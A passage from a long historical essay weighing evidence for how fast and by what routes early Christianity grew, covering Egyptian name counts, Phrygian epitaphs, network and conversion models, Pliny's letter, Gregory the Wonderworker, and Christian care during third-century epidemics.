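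Dosoo later gathered 162 manuscripts from the second to the twelfth century, which name 371 people. Using Depauw and Clarysse's list, he counted people as Christian if they or a parent had a Christian name. The Christian share rose to 29.9% in the fourth century and 50% in the fifth, then levelled off.

The timing agrees well with the tax lists, but the totals don't. Multiplying 29.9% by 3 would make 90% of these people Christian in the fourth century, and multiplying it by 5 would give an impossible 150%. Dosoo suggests that Christians may have used magic more than other people did, as their own preachers complained, and that ordinary Christians may have chosen biblical names more often than the families of bishops did. He adds that mothers' names may make Christians easier to spot, because Christian women shared a small stock of names, above all Mary. He advises readers to trust the trend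 in these figures but not their level.

The check is also only partly independent, because it uses different documents but the same list of Christian names. And since scholars can date magical texts only by their handwriting, usually to within a century or two, they cannot tell whether Christians became a majority by 318 or by 350.

### The match with Stark's curve

Stark worked out his curve before he knew of Bagnall's figures. A colleague pointed them out to him several years later, and he took the agreement as support for his growth rate. Turchin calls the curve a true prediction, meaning that Stark had not fitted it to the data that later confirmed it.

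The agreement is close for 310 and 313, as the table shows, but poor for 275 and 318. Even the close matches are weak evidence about the earlier centuries, because very different histories can lead to the same figure. If there had been 10,000 Christians in the year 40 instead of 1,000, growth of 29% per decade would also have brought them to 16% of the empire's population in 313. But there would have been about 45,000 in 100, compared with Stark's 7,500, and 565,000 in 200, compared with 218,000. The Egyptian lists cannot be used to tell these histories apart, because Bagnall found little of substance before the middle of the third century.

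Stark's curve is also meant to describe the whole empire, while the names come only from Egypt. If Egypt was more Christian than Gaul or Britain, as most historians suppose, 18% in Egypt implies a lower figure for the empire, and Stark's 16% is too high.

The name counts are a more serious problem for Heather's view that Christians made up only 1 or 2% of the empire before Constantine's conversion. Egypt had perhaps 5 million people. If 20 to 30% of them were Christian around 313, that province alone had 1 to 1.5 million Christians, as many as Heather allows for the entire empire. His figure can be right only if Depauw and Clarysse's multiplier is much too high. That is possible, since the share of people with Christian names was only a third to a fifth of their estimate of the Christian share. But a multiplier of 1 is certainly too low, because Christians with ordinary names are well attested.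 For example, a curse of the third or fourth century describes its two victims, Philoxenos and Pelagios, as a cantor and a priest, though their names don't show that they were Christian.

### Tombstones in Phrygia

Early Christians' graves mostly looked like their neighbours', but Phrygia, an inland region of western Asia Minor, is the main exception. In the upper Tembris valley, in the north, Christian families put up gravestones for their Christian dead with the words "Christians for Christians". One of these dates from 248 or 249, shortly before Decius ordered everyone to sacrifice. Further south, around Eumeneia, many epitaphs warn that anyone who disturbs the tomb "will have to reckon with God". Some of the men who used this formula were city councillors.

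Together, the stones show that Christians in parts of Phrygia were numerous and secure enough to declare their faith to their neighbours. They can't be used to work out what percentage of people were Christian, because only families with some money bought inscribed stones, and a few of the people who used the Eumeneian warning were Jews. How openly Christians declared their faith also doesn't necessarily reflect how many there were.

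Written sources also describe entirely Christian towns in Phrygia. Eusebius reports that during the Great Persecution soldiers surrounded a small town there and burned it with its people, all of whom, including the magistrates, had declared themselves Christians. In the 320s the people of Orcistus asked Constantine to restore their status as a city, arguing partly that everyone there was Christian. They had reason to exaggerate to a Christian emperor, but the claim had to be believable.

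Estimates of the Christian share of the empire by 300 would range from almost none to half, depending on whether a historian took Britain or Phrygia as typical. Such regional clusters also support Wipszycka's suspicion that whole villages in Egypt converted together.

### Cornelius's list of the Roman church

Only one text from before Constantine gives figures for the staff and dependants of a large church, a letter that Cornelius, the bishop of Rome, sent to the bishop of Antioch in 251. He wrote it to discredit a rival who also claimed to be bishop of Rome, and Eusebius copied part of it into his *History of the Church*. Cornelius counted 46 presbyters (priests), seven deacons, seven subdeacons, 42 acolytes, and 52 exorcists, readers and doorkeepers, which makes 154 clergy besides himself. The church also supported more than 1,500 widows and other people in need.

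Gibbon estimated the size of the church of Rome from the 1,500 people it supported. John Chrysostom said in his sermons that the church of Antioch had about 100,000 members in the late fourth century and supported 3,000 widows and virgins, or 3% of its members. If the 1,500 were also 3% of the church of Rome, it had 50,000 members. Gibbon put the city's population at about a million, which would make Christians at most a twentieth of it.

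The 3% is the weak step in this estimate. Chrysostom's 100,000 is a preacher's round number, and emperors had supported his church for decades. A larger share of Cornelius's church may have received help, because it had just come through a persecution that probably left some families destitute, and regular relief may have drawn in the poor. If one member in ten received help, the church had 15,000 members, and if one in twenty did, it had 30,000, roughly the minimum estimated by the German church historian Adolf von Harnack.

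Cornelius's figures for the clergy fit a Christian share of anywhere between 1 and 5% of the city. If each of the 46 presbyters served 200 people, the church had about 9,000 members, and if each served 1,000, it had 46,000. For the empire as a whole in 250, Ehrman's growth rates give a Christian share of about 1% and Stark's growth curve gives 2%. Cornelius's list is compatible with both, since the share was probably higher in Rome than in the empire as a whole.

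## How the faith spread between cities and between friends

Paul's letters are the oldest evidence of how Christianity spread from one town to another. The congregations they mention at Thessalonica, Philippi, Corinth, Ephesus and Rome were all in ports or on main roads. When Paul arrived in a new city, he needed lodgings, an income and people to talk to.

### Workshops, households and synagogues

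Paul reminds the Thessalonians that he worked night and day to avoid burdening them. According to Acts he was a tentmaker, and in Corinth he lodged and worked with Aquila and Priscilla, a Jewish couple in the same trade who had left Rome when the emperor Claudius expelled the Jews. The couple later moved to Ephesus, where a congregation met in their house. By the time Paul wrote to the Christians of Rome, they had returned to that city and were hosting another congregation. A workshop would have given a newcomer customers, fellow workers and long hours for conversation. But Paul never describes a conversion in a workshop, so its importance can only be inferred from how he lived.

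Sometimes whole households joined together. Paul says that he baptized the household of Stephanas in Corinth, and in Acts a cloth dealer called Lydia and a jailer, both at Philippi, are baptized with their households. A household could include slaves and other dependants as well as children, so converting its head might add several people to a small congregation at once, though some of them may have had little choice.

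But the rest of a household did not always follow. A congregation met in Philemon's house, yet his slave Onesimus became a Christian only after meeting Paul, who was then in prison. Paul also advised Corinthians whose husbands or wives had not converted.

In Acts, Paul goes first to the synagogue in almost every city, where he could expect to find god-fearers as well as Jews. His letters never describe a sermon in a synagogue, though the lashes he received show that he went to them. Stark thought synagogues kept supplying converts long after Paul. He supposed that the Jews outside Palestine, about five million by his count, had become lax about the law and would have been suited to a faith that kept their god and scriptures but dropped the law. Astral Codex Ten notes that he had no hard evidence about these Jews' religious lives.

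Other people besides Paul spread the faith between cities. He had not yet visited Rome when he wrote to the Christians there, around 57, but he greeted more than two dozen people by name. He had met some of them, such as Aquila and Priscilla, further east. Nobody knows who founded the church in Rome, but the most likely explanation is that Jews and others who travelled there on ordinary business brought the faith with them.

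### Cities joined by travel cost

In 2018 Fousek and colleagues tested how much of the spread ordinary travel could explain. They took 648 sites from ORBIS, Stanford University's model of Roman transport, which estimates the cost of travelling between them by road, river and sea around the year 200. Sea travel was far cheaper per kilometre, so a port across the water could count as closer than a town inland. They added estimates of city populations and the date of each city's first congregation, defined as a group of about 12 to 200 people. The dates came from three maps in a 1958 atlas, which show 54 places with congregations by 100, 111 by 200 and 594 by 304.

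To estimate how much contact two cities had, they used a gravity model, a formula that geographers and economists apply to travel and trade:

interaction = √(N1 × N2) / c²

N1 and N2 are the populations of the two cities, and c is the cost of travel between them. Making one city four times as large doubles the interaction, and doubling the cost of travel cuts it to a quarter. Other reasonable exponents gave similar results.

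By this measure Jerusalem had strong links with its neighbours and with distant Rome, but little contact with the small Christian towns clustered around the distant centres. The model therefore had to let each newly Christian city pass the faith on. To do this, the researchers converted the interactions into an "effective distance". If p is the share of a city's traffic that goes to another city, the effective distance between them is 1 − ln p, so a busy link is short and a rare one is long. A link with 1% of the traffic has a length of 5.6, and one with 20% has a length of 2.6. Two steps of 20% total 5.2, which is shorter than the direct 1% link, so the likelier route runs through the city in between. The lengths of the shortest routes from Jerusalem then give the order in which the faith is expected to reach each city.

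The expected order matched the recorded dates moderately well. Across 135 cities, the rank correlation was 0.43, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. Effective distance therefore accounts for about 18% of the variation in the order (0.43 squared). Some cities with a short effective distance got their first congregation much later than others equally close. But along the predicted routes, no city has an earlier date than the city before it.

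The model fits the first two centuries well but not the third, when cities that gained a congregation were no further from Jerusalem, in effective distance, than those that had gained one in the second. The atlas adds only 57 places between 100 and 200, then 483 between 200 and 304. Fousek and colleagues suggest, without testing either idea in their model, that Christianity had reached the steep part of the S-shaped curve that many innovations follow, and that the wars and epidemics of the third century may have weakened trust in the traditional cults.

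Some of the apparent acceleration may come from better surviving records rather than from a faster spread of churches. Ehrman's estimates for the whole empire imply about 160 Christians for each recorded place in the year 100, 1,400 in 200 and 4,900 in 300. If congregations had at most 200 members, there must have been nearly 800 of them in the year 200, but the atlas records only 111 places. Cities probably had many congregations each, and the atlas probably also misses most of the places, because it draws mainly on Christian writings, far more of which survive from the third century than from earlier.

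This also affects the two regions where the model fails. It gives many cities in Egypt and near Carthage a congregation in the first or second century, while the atlas shows most of them only in the third. Near Carthage the model may well be right. Other evidence suggests that Christianity was well established there by 180, and a council that Cyprian held in 256 recorded the opinions of 87 bishops, many from towns that no earlier text mentions as Christian. Fousek and colleagues think the records are unlikely to explain the mismatch in Egypt, because historians know so much about the region, and that something there may have resisted the new faith. Their confidence in the records seems misplaced, because the papyri that make Egypt so well known seldom mention anyone's religion.

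The sources are also a problem for the first century. The list of places with a congregation by AD 100 comes largely from the New Testament, much of which concerns Paul. A good fit for that period therefore mostly confirms that Paul and a few others travelled by cheap routes to large cities.

In a 2006 book, Stark tested the 31 largest cities and found that those within 1,000 miles of Jerusalem, and those with at least 75,000 people, were more likely to have a church by the year 100. He also proposed that Greek cities and cities with Jewish communities gained churches sooner. Fousek and colleagues left both factors out of their model because they could reproduce the general pattern without them. This does not show that synagogues were unimportant. The large ports of the eastern Mediterranean were where Greek-speaking Jews lived, so a model that uses only city size and travel cost would indirectly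 capture much of the synagogues' influence.

### The Unification Church and the Mormons

Travel can explain how Christians reached Corinth, but not why people there joined them. Stark's answer came from his time as a graduate student, when he and fellow student John Lofland set out to watch people convert. From early 1962 they observed a small group led by a Korean missionary. Lofland and Stark (1965) changed the names in *Becoming a World-Saver*, but the group was the beginning of the Unification Church in America. The church's founder in Korea taught that the world would return to the state of Eden by 1967.

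The missionary, whom they call Miss Lee, arrived in a university town in the Pacific Northwest in 1959 and won five committed converts in two years. The first was a housewife, followed by two of her neighbours, the husband of one of them, and one of the husband's co-workers. By mid-1963, after moving to a city further down the coast, the group had gained 15 more.

Lofland and Stark concluded that converts had met seven conditions. They felt acute and lasting strain, saw their problems in religious terms, and were already searching for a new faith. They met the group at a turning point, such as a move or the loss of a job. They formed a bond with at least one member and had no close ties outside the group that might hold them back. The seventh condition, daily contact with committed members, separated those who gave their lives to the group from those who only agreed with it.

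Several converts grew attached to members while they still found the doctrine odd, and Lofland and Stark wrote that "final conversion was coming to accept the opinions of one's friends". In another case, a newly married student had begun to accept the teaching, but his wife was embarrassed by the group. One night he came in tears to say he was leaving, though he still thought the message was probably true. He lost his belief only months later.

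Lofland and Stark had full information on only 15 converts, which is a small basis for a general theory, and they built the model from the same people it explains. Not every tie existed beforehand, either. The group found recruits mainly by attending other religious gatherings, where members pretended to be seekers themselves, and many of the friendships began there.

Later researchers tested the model on other groups. *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model* (Snow and Phillips, 1980) critically reassessed it with evidence from a Buddhist movement in America. *What Have We Learned From Process Models Of Conversion?* (Greil and Rudy, 1984) compared ten case studies, rejected several of the conditions, and singled out only two, bonds with members and intensive contact with them.

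Stark's *Extracting Social Scientific Models from Mormon History* draws a simpler rule from this work: people convert when their attachments to members of another religion outweigh their attachments to outsiders, and doctrine plays only a minor part at the start. The claim about outsiders has less support than the claim about members, since the absence of outside ties was not one of the two conditions that Greil and Rudy singled out. Astral Codex Ten adds that the rule cannot be literally true, because the second convert in a town would need to have almost no friends except the first, and could then hardly pass the faith on. The rule makes more sense as a claim that a person's odds of converting rise with the share of their friends who belong.

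The Mormon figures are the best-known support for the rule. Armand Mauss, a Mormon sociologist, gave Stark records of how missionaries had met possible converts and what came of it. According to a blog post, *Networks and Religion* (2014), Stark and his colleague William Bainbridge published these success rates in 1980:

| How the missionaries met the person | Share who converted |
|---|---|
| Knocking on doors | 0.1% |
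| A member passed on the name covertly | 7% |
| A member passed on the name openly | 8% |
| Meeting in the home of a Mormon friend or relative | about 50% |

Friendship alone does not explain the difference between 0.1% and 50%. People who agree to meet missionaries at a friend's house are usually curious already, and the friend has probably invited those most likely to say yes. Many people who answered the door to a stranger had no interest in any religion. Still, the figures show that missionaries used their time far better in members' homes. The church knew this, and an article in its official magazine told members to make friends with outsiders first and bring up religion later.

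Contact with strangers still played a part in the early growth of the Mormon church. Times and Seasons' *The Early Church, Social Networks, and Conversion* (2022), by a Mormon researcher who mapped who knew whom before joining, finds that the first members came mostly from a few families. But of 166 early members at Kirtland, Ohio, whose first contact he could trace, 47% said they had heard of the church through missionaries or printed material, though some may also have known members. A rare success with a stranger can open up a new network of friends and relatives. One convert with no earlier ties to the church provided its link to Sidney Rigdon, a preacher who then brought in more than a hundred of his congregation.

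The Mormon mission to Britain is harder to fit to the rule that faiths spread through personal ties. A handful of missionaries landed at Liverpool in 1837, preached publicly in the mill town of Preston, and baptized several hundred people by the end of the year (Stark 1998, *The Basis of Mormon Success*). By 1850 Britain had 30,747 Mormons, six in ten of the world's total. Stark credits the poverty of the industrial towns, churches that charged for seats, and the promise of land in America. Times and Seasons reports that he suspected personal ties mattered more than is apparent. That is plausible once there were a few hundred members, but it explains little about the first few months.

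Most other movements also spread through personal ties. David Snow and colleagues found in 1980 that every group they studied except the Hare Krishnas had recruited more than half its members through friends or relatives, and several had recruited more than 90% that way. In the review article *Networks and Religion*, Everton calls this pattern about as close to a law as the social sciences get. Everton also reports conflicting findings from China. One study found that illegal house churches recruited many members from outside their own networks, while another found that 90% of rural Christians had first learned of the faith through people they knew.

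### Ties in the ancient texts

Ancient writers describe conversion through marriage, work and the household, though seldom in any detail. Paul told Christians to stay with their unconverted husbands or wives, whom they might save. The First Letter of Peter advises wives to win their husbands over by their conduct, without a word. Justin, a Christian teacher in Rome in the middle of the second century, tells of a woman there who became a Christian, tried to reform her husband, failed and divorced him. He denounced her as a Christian, and the authorities executed the man who had taught her.

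These texts show that mixed marriages were common enough to need advice, but they don't show how often the advice worked. Astral Codex Ten reports that the historian Michele Salzman found few mixed marriages among some 400 fourth-century Roman aristocrats, and few wives who converted their husbands. These aristocrats were the richest people in the empire, so the finding may not hold for craftsmen's families.

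The best evidence that Christians won converts through their work comes from Celsus, an opponent of the faith. He complained that wool-workers, cobblers and laundry workers, who dared not speak in front of the master of the house, approached the children and some of the women in private. According to Celsus, they told them to ignore their fathers and teachers and come to the workshop if they wanted to learn the truth. He wanted Christians to look ignorant and sly, and may have made the scene up. But mocking them for recruiting in workshops would have been pointless if his readers thought they didn't do so.

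The people in the modern cases that Lofland and Stark observed made up their own minds, under the influence of friends. In a Roman household, however, the father or owner could often decide which gods the others honoured, so when a whole household accepted baptism, obedience may have mattered more than affection. A chart of who knew whom would not show which mattered more.

In *Religious networks in the Roman Empire* (2013), the archaeologist Anna Collar has shown that other religious ideas in the empire also travelled along social networks. She used large numbers of inscriptions to study military, ethnic and cultic networks, following changes among Jews outside Palestine, the cult of Jupiter Dolichenus, and the worship of Theos Hypsistos, "the highest god". Soldiers, for example, did much to spread the cult of Jupiter Dolichenus, taking it from Syria to the frontiers.

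Her work makes it more likely that Christianity also spread through networks. But the cult of Jupiter Dolichenus had a well-connected network and still disappeared during the third century, so having personal ties to spread along cannot be what set Christianity apart from cults that failed. Historians also cannot repeat her method on the early Christians, who left almost no inscriptions before the third century that identify them as Christians.

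The texts describe other routes too. Justin says that an old man, a stranger he met by the sea, turned him from Plato to the prophets. His pupil Tatian says that reading the scriptures persuaded him. Acts and many later writers credit public preaching and miracles. But Justin and Tatian were educated men, and most converts left no account. Stark's modern converts also came to describe the doctrine as their reason for joining, although he remembered when they had found it strange. Ancient conversion stories may have changed with retelling in the same way.

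The evidence is too thin to show what share of converts came through personal ties. The rule that people convert when their ties to believers outweigh their other ties is also hard to test on ancient converts, because we can judge their attachments only by what they did. If the Roman woman Justin describes converted in spite of her husband, a defender of the rule can reply that her Christian friends must have meant more to her. The case for ties in antiquity rests on their importance in most modern movements and on a few texts that fit. It is reasonable as long as it doesn't exclude preaching, reading or chance meetings.

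### Why the network had to stay open

A movement can keep growing through friendships only while its members have friends outside it. According to Snow and colleagues, the Hare Krishnas required members to cut their outside ties, and so had to look for recruits in public places. Stark adds that a movement which mainly attracts lonely people grows slowly even without such a rule, because each brings few new contacts. To grow as fast as early Christianity did, a movement needs converts who bring in their own relatives and workmates.

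But outside friends can also draw members away. In a doomsday group that Stark and Bainbridge studied, 14% of the leaders' close relatives left, compared with 25% of people related to those relatives and two-thirds of members with no relatives in the group. Researchers have likewise found that voluntary associations lose members at the edge, who have fewer ties inside and more outside, faster than those at the centre.

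Christians demanded exclusive worship but were generally free to mix with outsiders. When the Corinthians took Paul to mean that they should avoid all immoral people, he replied that he had meant immoral Christians, since to avoid the others they would have to leave the world. They could accept an unbeliever's dinner invitation and eat what was served without asking where it came from, unless somebody pointed out that it was meat from a sacrifice. Around 197 Tertullian, though strict himself, told the magistrates that Christians used the same markets, baths, shops and inns as everyone else, and sailed, farmed and traded alongside them. He was defending Christians against the charge of being useless to society and had reason to exaggerate, but he also complained about Christians who saw no conflict between their faith and their jobs, which suggests that this part of the defence was true.

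## Preaching, miracles and exclusive worship in Pontus

Aquila, Paul's host in Corinth, came from Pontus, a region on the southern shore of the Black Sea that Christianity reached early. The First Letter of Peter greets Christians there, and around 112 the governor Pliny found so many of them that he suspended their trials and wrote to the emperor Trajan for advice. In the fourth century, Christians further inland told stories about Gregory the Wonderworker, a bishop who had converted almost a whole city. Pliny's letter and the stories about Gregory both bear on what persuaded people once they had heard about the new god, which a chart of personal ties doesn't show.

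### Pliny's letter and Trajan's reply

In his letter, translated in *Pliny on the Christians*, the governor admitted that he had never attended a trial of Christians. He did not know whether to treat children like adults, whether to pardon people who had given up the faith, or whether merely being a Christian was a crime. In the meantime, when informers denounced people, he asked them three times whether they were Christians, threatening punishment. He executed those who kept saying yes, except for Roman citizens, whom he sent to Rome. He thought such obstinacy deserved punishment whatever they believed.

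Then an anonymous list of names appeared, and Pliny devised a test. He had statues of the gods and an image of Trajan brought into court, and told the accused to call on the gods, offer incense and wine to the image, and curse Christ. He had heard that nobody could force a real Christian to do any of this. Some of the accused said they had never been Christians, passed the test and went free. Others also passed, but said they had once been Christians and had stopped, some three years earlier and a few as many as 25.

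These former members told Pliny that they used to meet before dawn on a fixed day, sing a hymn to Christ "as to a god", and swear not to steal, cheat, commit adultery or keep money entrusted to them. They said they met again later for a meal of ordinary food, a custom they gave up when he banned associations on Trajan's orders. To check the story, he tortured two slave women, whom the Christians called deaconesses, and found only what he considered a depraved superstition.

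Pliny wrote to Trajan because so many people, of every age and rank and both sexes, were in danger of prosecution. The "contagion" had spread to villages and farms as well as cities, but he thought he could stop it. The almost deserted temples were filling again, long-neglected rites had resumed, and people were once more buying animals for sacrifice.

Trajan approved of what Pliny had done. Governors were not to seek Christians out, and they were to ignore anonymous accusations. If an accuser proved the charge, the governor had to punish the offender, but anyone who denied being a Christian and worshipped the gods should go free, whatever he had done in the past. Until the empire-wide persecutions of the third century, most Christians were therefore safe unless a neighbour accused them.

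The claim about the temples is the least reliable part of the letter. Emptying a province's temples would have taken far more Christians than the growth curves show for the entire empire at that date. Pliny also wanted permission to pardon those who repented, and it helped his case if there were many Christians and the temples were recovering quickly. The range of people involved is easier to believe, because he had just questioned some of them.

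The letter also gives rare evidence that people left the church. Someone who had given up the faith 25 years earlier must have joined by about 87. Pliny does not say how many had left, so nobody can calculate the rate of departures. Modern estimates of growth are all net figures, so if many members left, the church must have gained more converts than the totals suggest. Pliny gives no hint of how people had joined and mentions neither preachers nor miracles, but he was not asking about that.

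### Gregory the Wonderworker

Gregory came from a rich non-Christian family in Neocaesarea, an inland city outside the province that Pliny had governed. In the 230s he set out to study Roman law in Beirut, but went on to Caesarea in Palestine and studied there for years under Origen. He returned home around 240, became bishop of his city, and probably died in the 270s.

Basil, a bishop whose family came from Pontus, wrote in around 375 that Gregory the Wonderworker "found only seventeen Christians" and brought all the people of town and country to God (translation in Erizos 2016, *E01103*, an entry in an Oxford database of saints' cults). About five years later Basil's brother, Gregory of Nyssa, told the story at much greater length in *The Life of Gregory the Wonderworker*. He added that the Wonderworker, shortly before his death, searched the city and its surroundings for people who still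 worshipped the old gods and learned that there were only 17. The Wonderworker thanked God that he was leaving his successor as many idolaters as he had found Christians.

One English translation has 70 idolaters, but Van Dam (1982), in *Hagiography and History*, gives 17, and the remark makes sense only if the number of idolaters at the end equals the number of Christians at the start. The matching numbers are a reason for doubt, especially since Basil does not mention the 17 idolaters. The implied growth is also extraordinary. If Neocaesarea had 10,000 people, going from 17 Christians to nearly the whole city in 30 years would mean growth of about 740% per decade, more than twice the highest rate in Ehrman's estimates.

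Gregory of Nyssa credits most of these conversions to wonders. In his account, the bishop shelters from a storm in a temple on the way to the city and drives out its god by praying there all night. The temple keeper threatens him, then is impressed and asks for the god back. The bishop hands him a note, "Gregory to Satan: enter", and the god returns. The keeper wants to hear about a power that can command gods, but objects that a god would not take a human body. He asks for another miracle, so the bishop makes a huge boulder move by itself. The keeper believes at once and leaves his wife, children and priesthood to follow him.

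In another story, the crowd at a festival is so dense that people pray, "Zeus, make a place for us." A plague then makes room by killing many of them, and the survivors turn to the bishop, whose prayers keep it out of their houses. The story can hardly record the crowd's actual words, because the prayer comes from the Book of Isaiah, as MacDougall (2016) notes in *Gregory of Nyssa's Life of Gregory Thaumaturgus and the Conversion of Neocaesarea*.

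Van Dam shows that little of this goes back to the third century. Gregory of Nyssa had apparently read none of the bishop's own writings. He relied on sayings handed down by families and churches, and on stories attached to things people could still see, such as a dried-up lake and a tree that had supposedly grown from the bishop's staff. He also seems to have invented a period of study in Alexandria. The persecution under Decius is the only episode with a firm date. Eusebius, writing some forty or fifty years after the bishop's death, knew about his studies and career but reported no miracles.

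It is reasonably certain that Gregory was a real bishop with a famous teacher, that he led a church in Neocaesarea for about thirty years, and that local people in the 370s remembered him as a wonderworker. His own letter about the Gothic raids of the 250s is better evidence of the church's size than the story that he found seventeen Christians in the city and left seventeen pagans. In it he sets rules for Christians who had kept other people's property after the raids, held escaped captives as their own, or guided the raiders. By about 260, then, there were enough Christians in Pontus for quite a few to have committed such offences.

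### What moved people to convert

Ramsay MacMullen's *Christianizing the Roman Empire* (1984) emphasizes stories like those about Gregory, arguing that exorcisms and cures performed before witnesses won over most ordinary converts. These people already believed that gods proved themselves by what they could do, and few had the time or education for doctrine. Seeing one god drive out another gave them a reason to stop worshipping the defeated god as well as to honour the stronger one.

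Several second-century writers support this view. Justin says that Christians in Rome and elsewhere had cured possessed people whom other exorcists had failed to help. Irenaeus, bishop of Lyon around 180, adds that people whom Christians had freed from demons often joined the church. Even Celsus accepted that Christians seemed to have some power of this kind, though he attributed it to spells and the names of demons.

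However, Justin and Irenaeus wanted to prove that their god was the strongest, and healing was not unique to Christians. In the middle of the second century, a prophet named Alexander set up an oracle on the Black Sea coast, in the province Pliny had governed. The oracle's god was a snake called Glycon, supposedly a new form of Asclepius, the god of healing, and clients came from as far away as Rome. The satirist Lucian, who thought Alexander a fraud, reports that he complained that Pontus was full of atheists and Christians and had them chased away from his rites. Since Glycon's cult also offered healing, cures alone probably don't explain why Christianity spread in the region.

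Van Dam doubts that preaching did much to convert people in Pontus. He argues that Gregory of Neocaesarea would have preached in educated Greek in a region where people spoke many local languages, and that people in the Life are moved more by what they see than by what they hear. The argument about language applies better to the villages than to Neocaesarea, where people put up tombstones in Greek. In the Life, Gregory also preaches and heals at the same time, before a crowd that gathers at his door at daybreak.

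Other historians give more weight to teaching, which took very different forms. Celsus, a critic of Christianity, says that some Christians told people to believe without asking questions. Justin taught more like a philosopher, in rooms above a bath-house in Rome that were open to anyone. He had been converted by argument himself, but he also wrote that, while still a Platonist, he saw how fearlessly Christians faced death and concluded that the rumours about their crimes were false.

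Alan Kreider, an American church historian, argued in *The Patient Ferment of the Early Church* (2016) that Christians' conduct mattered more to the church's growth than miracles or arguments. Christians had no organized missions after the first generations and did not admit outsiders to their main worship, so most people could judge them only by how they behaved. Cyprian drew up 120 rules for Christians in Carthage, and Kreider points out that none requires winning converts. The *Apostolic Tradition*, a church manual of uncertain date, prescribes up to three years of instruction before baptism and requires those who brought the candidates to vouch for them. Justin says that some violent men reformed after seeing how patiently their Christian neighbours bore injuries, or how honestly Christians did business.

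The oath Pliny recorded, with its promise to return other people's money, fits this account well, but the letter about the looters does not. Nobody knows how many churches followed the *Apostolic Tradition*, and Gregory of Nyssa describes a much quicker process, with newcomers hurrying to a first meeting on the evening of the day they began their instruction. He also says that after the persecution the bishop set up yearly festivals for the martyrs, because he saw that simple people still clung to the pleasures of the old feasts and hoped they would become more serious in time. Kreider's account of long training may be a better description of what strict bishops wanted than of what happened when large numbers joined.

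### One hundred worshippers

Ehrman attributes Christianity's growth to two features that no other religion in the empire combined. Christians required converts to give up all other gods, and they wanted everyone to convert. He illustrates this with an example he credits to MacMullen.

Suppose two preachers address 100 people who worship the traditional gods. One wins 50 of them over to Asclepius, and the other wins 50 over to Christ. The new devotees of Asclepius continue to sacrifice to Jupiter and to their household gods, so the other gods lose no worshippers. The Christians stop sacrificing to any of the gods, including Asclepius, so the traditional cults lose half their worshippers.

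The Christian preacher doesn't have to be as persuasive as his rival. If Christians convert one in ten of the remaining non-Christians in each generation and no convert goes back, then of every 100 non-Christians, 90 are left after one generation, 81 after two and 35 after ten. The result is the same however many of them begin to worship Asclepius in the meantime. Jews also worshipped only one god, but Ehrman says most did not mind whether others joined them.

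The example depends on converts staying, and Pliny met several who had left. If Christians win one in ten non-Christians in each generation but lose one in ten of their own, their number levels off at 50 of the 100. If they lose three in ten, it levels off at 25. The example also depends on converts giving up the other gods. In a later post, Ehrman concedes that not all did, but thinks enough did to change the result.

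A reader of Ehrman's blog objected that a stricter demand puts people off. You might persuade a man to wear a kilt now and then, the reader wrote, but hardly to wear nothing else for the rest of his life. Converts to Christianity had to give up the old gods, while new devotees of Asclepius did not, but this demand should also have made converts harder to win. Ehrman answers that Christianity could grow even if Christians failed to persuade most of the people they talked to.

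The arithmetic explains why the growth of Christianity took worshippers from other cults while the growth of the cult of Isis did not, but it can't explain why anyone converted. Another reader made this point, adding that Christians worshipped exclusively because of what they believed about God, not as a strategy. Ehrman agreed that it was not a strategy. He attributes conversion to the promise of eternal life and the threat of eternal punishment, with miracles as proof of both.

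### Strangers or friends

Ehrman thinks people mostly heard about miracles rather than seeing them. In *Inside the Conversion Tactics of the Early Christian Church* (2018), he retells a legend in which the apostle John prays in the temple of Artemis at Ephesus, the altar splits, the roof falls on the priest, and the crowd immediately converts. Ehrman takes the legend as evidence of what Christians told each other and their neighbours. In his view, such stories convinced people one at a time, as they heard them from someone they knew.

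On this account, miracles, workshop teaching and good conduct all worked through personal ties. People had to know a Christian, for example, to notice how he treated his debtors. Only the public exorcisms MacMullen describes could have brought in large numbers of strangers, and the growth rates do not require that. At 34% per decade, a congregation of 100 needed only about five new adults a year, and one household impressed by a cure could have supplied them.

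Historians would need records like those of the Mormon missionaries, showing how each convert first met the faith, to separate the explanations. Without them, they can only look for indirect signs. If public miracles caused most conversions, the number of Christians should have risen suddenly wherever a famous healer went, among people without Christian relatives. If personal ties caused most of them, growth should have been slower and followed families and trades. The story of Neocaesarea describes a sudden jump, but a century of retelling could have produced that. Even in this story, a rich citizen named Musonius took the bishop into his house when he first arrived, and Musonius's family was still proud of it in the fourth century.

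A few direct answers survive from Justin's trial in Rome, around 165. The prefect asked whether Justin had made his companions Christians. One of them, Paeon, said he had received the faith from his parents. Another, an imperial slave named Euelpistus, said he had enjoyed listening to Justin, but that he too had received the faith from his parents.

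## Care for the sick and family size as sources of growth

Paeon and Euelpistus told the prefect that they had received their faith from their parents, so no preacher had needed to convert them. A religious group also grows if its members have more children than their neighbours or if fewer of them die young. In *The Rise of Christianity*, Stark argued that Christians had both advantages because they nursed each other through two great epidemics, which began around 165 and 250, and refused to kill unwanted babies, most of whom were girls. Much better evidence survives of what Christians did during the second epidemic, above all in Carthage and Alexandria.

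### Carthage and Alexandria

In *On the Mortality* (*Treatise 7*), Cyprian described the symptoms of the plague to his congregation in Carthage. Patients had constant diarrhoea and vomiting, sores in the throat and bloodshot eyes. Some lost feet or parts of their limbs to gangrene, and others went deaf or blind.

Pontius, Cyprian's deacon and biographer, says in *Life and Passion of St. Cyprian* that people fled, put their own friends out of doors and left corpses lying all over the city. Cyprian called the Christians together and told them that looking after their own people was nothing remarkable, and that they should do more than pagans did and love even their enemies. The rich then gave money and the poor gave their labour. According to Pontius, this help went to everyone, whether Christian or not.

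Dionysius, the bishop of Alexandria, described an epidemic in the city in an Easter letter, part of which survives in Eusebius's *Church History*. He wrote that most of the Christians visited the sick without a thought for themselves, and that many caught the disease and died, including presbyters and deacons. He thought such a death hardly inferior to martyrdom. Christians closed the eyes of their dead, washed and dressed the bodies and carried them to burial, and soon afterwards others did the same for them. The pagans, he wrote, pushed people out at the first sign of illness and threw them half dead into the streets.

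Dionysius says that the Christians "held fast to each other", and DeVore (2020), in *‘The Only Event Mightier Than Everyone’s Hope’*, takes the care Dionysius describes as care for fellow Christians. The claim that Christians also nursed pagans in this epidemic therefore rests mainly on Pontius, who was writing in praise of Cyprian, a martyred bishop. Pontius mentions no pagan who converted because of this care. He says that pagans would probably have believed at once if they had heard Cyprian's speech, and he complains that the city rewarded Cyprian with exile.

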